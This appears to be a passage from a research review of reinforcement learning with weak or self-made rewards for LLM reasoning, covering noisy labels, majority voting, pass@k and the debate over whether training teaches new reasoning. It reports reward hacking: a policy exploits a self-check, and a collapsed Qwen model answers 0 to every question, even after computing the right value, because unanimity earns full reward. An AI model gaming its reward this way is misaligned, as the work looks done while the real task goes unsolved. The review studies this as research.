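The team then varied each property by altering correct rewards on an arithmetic task with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. Stronger dependence on the policy helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong, so it makes the outcome depend more on what the model already gets right.

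False positives did more damage than false negatives when the amount of noise was fixed. However, J can still vary when the total number of errors is fixed. If a policy is right 70% of the time and 20% of all its answers are misjudged, J is 0.33 when all the errors are false positives and 0.71 when they are all false negatives. This difference could explain much of the result once the policy is right more often than wrong.

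When the policies trained on real self-made rewards, the noise grew and a larger share of the errors were false positives. Tan and colleagues tried to weaken this feedback loop by training two policies that share their votes. Their method also gives partial credit to minority answers when the vote is close and merges the two policies at the end. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

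| Reward | Average accuracy | Share of the gain from correct answers | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 25.7% | – | 54.8% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 55% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 61% | 48.3% |
| Shared votes of two policies | 37.5% | 89% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 100% | 55.5% |

All three self-made rewards in the table raised average accuracy but lowered pass@8. The policies became more reliable on some problems and stopped solving others, as expected from sharpening. Sharing votes reduced the drop in pass@8 but did not eliminate it, perhaps because two policies trained from the same starting model make many of the same mistakes. A reward based on a judging model's verdicts did much worse, cutting average accuracy to 13.4%.

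### How much outside checking is enough?

A policy can sometimes check its own work if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression, then answered a second prompt asking whether the expression was correct, and its verdict became the reward. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the check, but then recovered, and true performance kept rising. However, success could depend on the checking prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two prompts, while its instruction-tuned version improved with both.

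Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of a proof, provides a more independent check. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe a method that requires a Lean proof before it trusts the majority answer. For three models, this method matched training on correct answers. One of them averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks with the method and 35.56 with correct answers. The check wasn't perfect, because Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement, and the software that translates the problem into Lean can get that statement wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for the pipeline.

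Even a poor verifier can help if it only adjusts the vote. Another team in the survey used a verifier with a precision of 25% to 39%. Giving more weight to the answers it accepted beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the answers it rejected made results worse. With weighting, a correct answer that the verifier wrongly rejects can still win the vote.

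Correctly labelling some of the problems also works if the developer chooses them well. Gupta and Joshi report that labelling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when they targeted their choices, but not when they chose at random. The difference may come from how many wrong labels remain. One study found that the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems. Labelling a random fifth of the problems would leave wrong labels on about 21% of the full set, while labelling only those with wrong majority answers would leave about 6%. Real targeting would fall between the two, since nobody knows beforehand which majority answers are wrong. Methods that use no outside information can delay collapse, but they can't correct a wrong answer that the policy consistently gives.

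Yang and colleagues developed DE-Venus, a framework that can use a few trusted labels to judge which of the model's own labels are reliable. They report that some configurations with 10% of the labels outperformed training with all of them. A full set of correct labels should be at least as informative as a tenth of it, so the advantage may come from errors in the full set, from leaving out unhelpful problems, or from variation between runs.

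## What must the model bring for a weak reward to work?

Random rewards, majority votes and training on a single example have all improved Qwen models in mathematics, but they have often failed to improve Llama models. The rewards were the same, so the difference must come from the models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the property that explains it. They trained both families with few examples, wrong labels and rewards derived from the models' own outputs, then tried to give a Llama model the property it lacked.

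### Learning from eight problems

The team used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, some with an extra trillion tokens of mathematical pre-training, and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The problems covered mathematics, science, and a "graph" domain made up of two computer-generated puzzles that are probably rare in pre-training data. The team trained with GRPO for 496 steps, using eight rollouts per prompt. They made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

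In the first test, the training set had only eight problems, and every step used all of them. A model could memorize so few answers, so the team tracked how soon the training reward stopped rising. They define the saturation step as the first step at which the average reward r̄ reaches 99% of its highest value in the run:

$$t_{\text{sat}} = \min\{\,t : \bar r_t \ge 0.99\,\max_s \bar r_s\,\}$$

The table shows this step for training on mathematics, with the gain in percentage points up to that step.

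| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 |

An appendix to the paper gives 42.6 and 15.8 for the two gains of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Scores changed little after saturation. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a model that takes long to saturate is learning methods it can use elsewhere, while one that saturates quickly is memorizing. The selection procedure gives each model problems that it initially solves between one and eight times in 16 attempts, so Llama did not simply get an easier set.

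Another, more mechanical explanation is that GRPO makes no update when all the rollouts for a problem are correct. A model that masters its eight problems by step 55 therefore has little left to learn from, whether or not it memorized them.

How early a model saturates only imperfectly predicts how much it gains. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated well before its mathematical version but gained at least as much on MATH-500. On one of the graph puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B saturated at step 29 and gained 10.1 points, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B saturated at step 150 and gained 8.3. On the other puzzle, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 19.8 points and Llama-3.1-8B only 1.8.

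Some of Qwen's gains also look too broad to be new reasoning. Training on eight graph puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.0 points. Rahman and colleagues count this as transfer between domains, but the same model gained 21.4 points from Shao and colleagues' random rewards. Both kinds of training may have taught it to finish and present its answers. The Llama models had already been tuned to follow instructions, so they probably had less to gain from this. A run with a format reward would have helped to distinguish transfer from learning to finish and present answers.

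### What a single example shows

Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on just one problem can produce significant gains. Knowing the answer to one problem doesn't help on a benchmark, so a broad improvement must come mainly from behaviour the model already has. But the reward has a J of 1 on that problem, so unlike a coin toss, it favours whichever of the model's methods reach the right answer. Shao and colleagues found that one-example training often failed outside the Qwen family, which suggests that the model must already have good methods for the reward to favour.

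Rahman and colleagues' results with larger training sets support this view. At the point where the eight-problem mathematics runs saturated, runs with 2,048 problems averaged 0.5 to 1.1 points lower on the mathematics benchmarks. More problems therefore did not increase the early gains, but they mattered later for Llama, which needed at least 512 problems for what the team considers meaningful generalization.

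### Wrong labels and self-made rewards

For the second test, the team took a random share of 2,048 problems and replaced each reference answer with the model's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts. The paper describes the results mostly as thresholds.

| Model and domain | 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics and science | Mostly close to clean | Keeps its gains | Keeps its gains | Some improvement |
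| Qwen, graph puzzles | Mostly close to clean | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Llama, mathematics and science | Mostly close to clean | Worse | Worse | Worse |

On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost identically at every noise level, which suggests that the model learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

A loss as small as the 1.5 points Zhu and Kang measured at 10% noise could look "close to clean" on a graph. If 16.4% of the labels counted as wrong were actually correct, as in the data they screened, a nominal noise rate of 70% would really be about 59%, so the Qwen models may have tolerated less noise than the table suggests.

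In the third test, with 1,024 problems, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved reliably from majority voting, in both mathematics and science. Rewarding self-certainty eventually made every model collapse. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while from majority voting on science questions, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was giving the same answer to different questions. In one response it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then put 0 in the answer box. Every rollout answered 0, so this response earned full reward, even though the model could evidently still solve the problem. The same exploit could explain the worst collapses in He and colleagues' experiments.

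### Does the reasoning support the answer?

Rahman and colleagues first suspected that the failing models explored too few approaches. To measure diversity, they had GPT-4o sort 16 responses to a problem by strategy. If K is the number of strategies and p_i is the share of responses using strategy i, the score is

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{e^{H}-1}{K-1}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

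and it is zero when there is only one strategy. Llama scored higher than Qwen on the mathematics training problems, yet improved less on new ones, so diversity did not predict success.

However, because of the division by K − 1, this measures how evenly a model uses its strategies, not how many it has. A model that uses two strategies eight times each scores 1, while a model with seven strategies scores only 0.47 if it uses one of them in 10 of its 16 responses. The result therefore doesn't show whether having more strategies would help.

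The team then measured reasoning faithfulness, which they define as whether the written reasoning supports the final answer, even if that answer is wrong. Elsewhere, the term often means that the text reflects how the model really reached its answer, which this test can't measure. The team sampled 16 responses to each of eight training problems at several points during training, and OpenAI's o3 labelled each response as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. In mathematics, the reasoning supported a much smaller share of Llama's correct answers than of Qwen's.

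Faithfulness alone separated the models less well in science, where nearly all of them scored high, and on the graph puzzles, where Qwen and Llama had similar scores. Only diversity among faithful responses matched success in all three domains. The team adopted this combined measure after neither faithfulness nor diversity had worked in every domain by itself.

The labels are fairly reliable, but they were checked only on responses from one Qwen model, while the main finding concerns Llama. In those checks, o3's agreement with two other judges was 0.75 and 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

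These measurements also leave the direction of cause unclear. The team treats faithfulness as a property that a model has before reinforcement learning, but tracked it during training on the same eight problems. A model that had memorized an answer could give it after poor reasoning, so memorization might cause low faithfulness.

### Changing the model before training

Changing the starting model is a better test of cause. Rahman and colleagues started with two copies of the Llama-3.2-3B base model and further pre-trained one on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned two versions of each copy on 43,500 problems, one with full reasoning traces and the other with final solutions alone, and trained all four models with each weak reward. The table shows how much each model then improved on new problems.

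| Starting model | Eight examples | Majority vote | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, final solutions | None | None | None |
| Original, reasoning traces | Modest | Modest | None |
| Further pre-trained, final solutions | None | None | Modest |
| Further pre-trained, reasoning traces | Largest | Largest | Largest |

The team concludes that fine-tuning on reasoning traces was necessary for substantial learning and that mathematical pre-training amplified its effect. The modest gain in the third row is a small exception. Extra compute alone can't explain the results, because the third model had the same 52 billion tokens of pre-training as the fourth. Models fine-tuned on traces also gave more faithful responses and took longer to saturate.

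This is good evidence that a model's earlier training causes much of the difference in how it responds to weak rewards. Llama's failures were not fixed by its architecture, and Mao and colleagues' OLMo checkpoints from different stages of development responded differently to random rewards.

The experiment doesn't establish that faithfulness is the cause. A model trained on reasoning traces also learns methods, habits of checking and longer answers, and the traces contained almost four times as many tokens as the final solutions. Separating these effects would require another set of traces that use the same methods but end in answers the reasoning doesn't support.

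The off-the-shelf Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, included for comparison, made no progress with any of the weak rewards in this experiment, although it had gained 10.8 points from eight examples in the first test. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens in the first test and 8,192 in this experiment, so the earlier gain may have come partly from learning to finish within the limit.

### Can correct rewards teach new reasoning?

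These results fit the view that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model use reasoning it already has more often. Researchers disagree about whether this is true, even when the rewards are correct. If it is, a weak reward only has to favour the better reasoning the model already produces. If training can also teach new methods, an inaccurate reward could do more harm.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trained models solve problems that their base models can't solve even in many attempts. It compared pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, for Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and for Llama-3.1-8B, and also tested models on code and visual problems. Trained models did better in one attempt, but base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On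 Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model's pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained model's.

Average pass@1 can rise while average pass@256 falls. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 90% but lowers it on another from 2% to 0.05%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 56%. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

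Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, so researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The base model solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid solution. The trained model also solved 25, with valid solutions to 23. Guessing therefore can't explain the base model's coverage on this set.

They also found that the trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, and concluded that the base model could already produce that reasoning. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, which could hide a new idea. In a 1,000-token solution, one decisive token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only 1.4% compared with a token of probability one.

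A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses did better than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can supply new methods while current RLVR can't. Their conclusion agrees with the theoretical result that RLVR can't directly reinforce an answer the policy never samples.

### Replies to the pass@k result

Liu and colleagues replied in 2025 that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. A different reply accepts that pass@256 falls but denies that this rules out new reasoning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that standard training spends most of its effort on problems where pass@256 can't improve. If a model succeeds with probability p, the benefit of a small increase in p is

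$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256 there, but it can make the policy concentrate on fewer solutions and lose the rare solutions it had for other problems.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through the MATH dataset, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between passes 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Longer ordinary training therefore made the decline in pass@256 worse.

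Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, though later more problems went from solved to unsolved than the reverse. Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a model's success rate on a problem stays at 0.2%, it will fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so about 24% of problems with that success rate would seem newly solved in a second set of 256 attempts.

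Their intervention is more convincing. Updating the policy only on problems with no correct answer in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These groups would give GRPO no learning signal, so the method presumably works by making failed answers less likely and other answers more likely.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, produced a larger expansion with help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, the teacher wrote solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the policy could solve, and the policy learned from them before training with GRPO. Across five Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Since the teacher supplied some of the reasoning, the result supports Yue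 and colleagues' account more than it contradicts it.

The order of training may matter too. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@k at larger k when the model had already learned from solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pre-training checkpoint, it raised pass@32 as well. But 32 attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't already solve a problem. If the success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 5%, for example, pass@32 rises from 28% to 81%.

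### What changes inside the model?

The newest studies disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints. Its pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high starting coverage as proof that the knowledge was already there. Yet the share of problems unsolved in 256 attempts fell by more than two fifths, which is a modest expansion by Yue and colleagues' test. Bangera and Gupta have stronger support from classifiers used to detect signs of reasoning mistakes in the model's internal activity. These worked about equally well at every checkpoint, which suggests that the model had not become better at representing mistakes.

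*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also found that short training mostly changed presentation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features people can interpret, to find what training had amplified in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The features mainly marked things like step breaks and mathematical symbols. Adding them to the original model raised its strict accuracy, which requires the correct answer format, from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model.

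But accuracy scored regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps. This is evidence that longer training brought real improvement, although it doesn't show that the solutions were new. In a related test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 29 problems changed from wrong to right after training, and the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. It solved them on a single attempt 23.5% of the time, so they were not at the edge of its ability.

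By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that appeared linked to reasoning only later in training, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. That interpretation needs a behavioural test, because a feature can become more active without giving a model a new ability. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how training data affects outputs, attributes RLVR's benefit to new capability at 7 billion parameters and mostly to more efficient sampling at 32 billion. It infers this from RLVR's advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which shrinks as models get larger, but that could also happen because fine-tuning works better in larger models.

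The evidence favours Yue and colleagues' account of ordinary training, in which most of the gain comes from solutions the base model could already find. It doesn't support their stronger claim that the base model sets a fixed limit, because training aimed at unsolved problems can raise pass@256. Also, no finite number of failed attempts proves that the base model could never find a solution.

### How far do these findings apply?

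The training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey rely on Qwen in 44 of 46 cases, mostly test mathematics, and rarely use models with more than 32 billion parameters. Several of the main results rest on a single random seed. Researchers have therefore tested weak rewards mostly on models with strong mathematical pre-training, where Rahman and colleagues found them most likely to succeed.

Rahman and colleagues compared only two model families, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and tested the intervention on one Llama model in one domain. If their results hold more widely, a Qwen model should lose its tolerance for weak rewards on an unfamiliar task, as it did on the graph puzzles, and other models should gain that tolerance with suitable preparation. Few teams have tested either prediction, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors in long tasks where a model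 acts as an agent.
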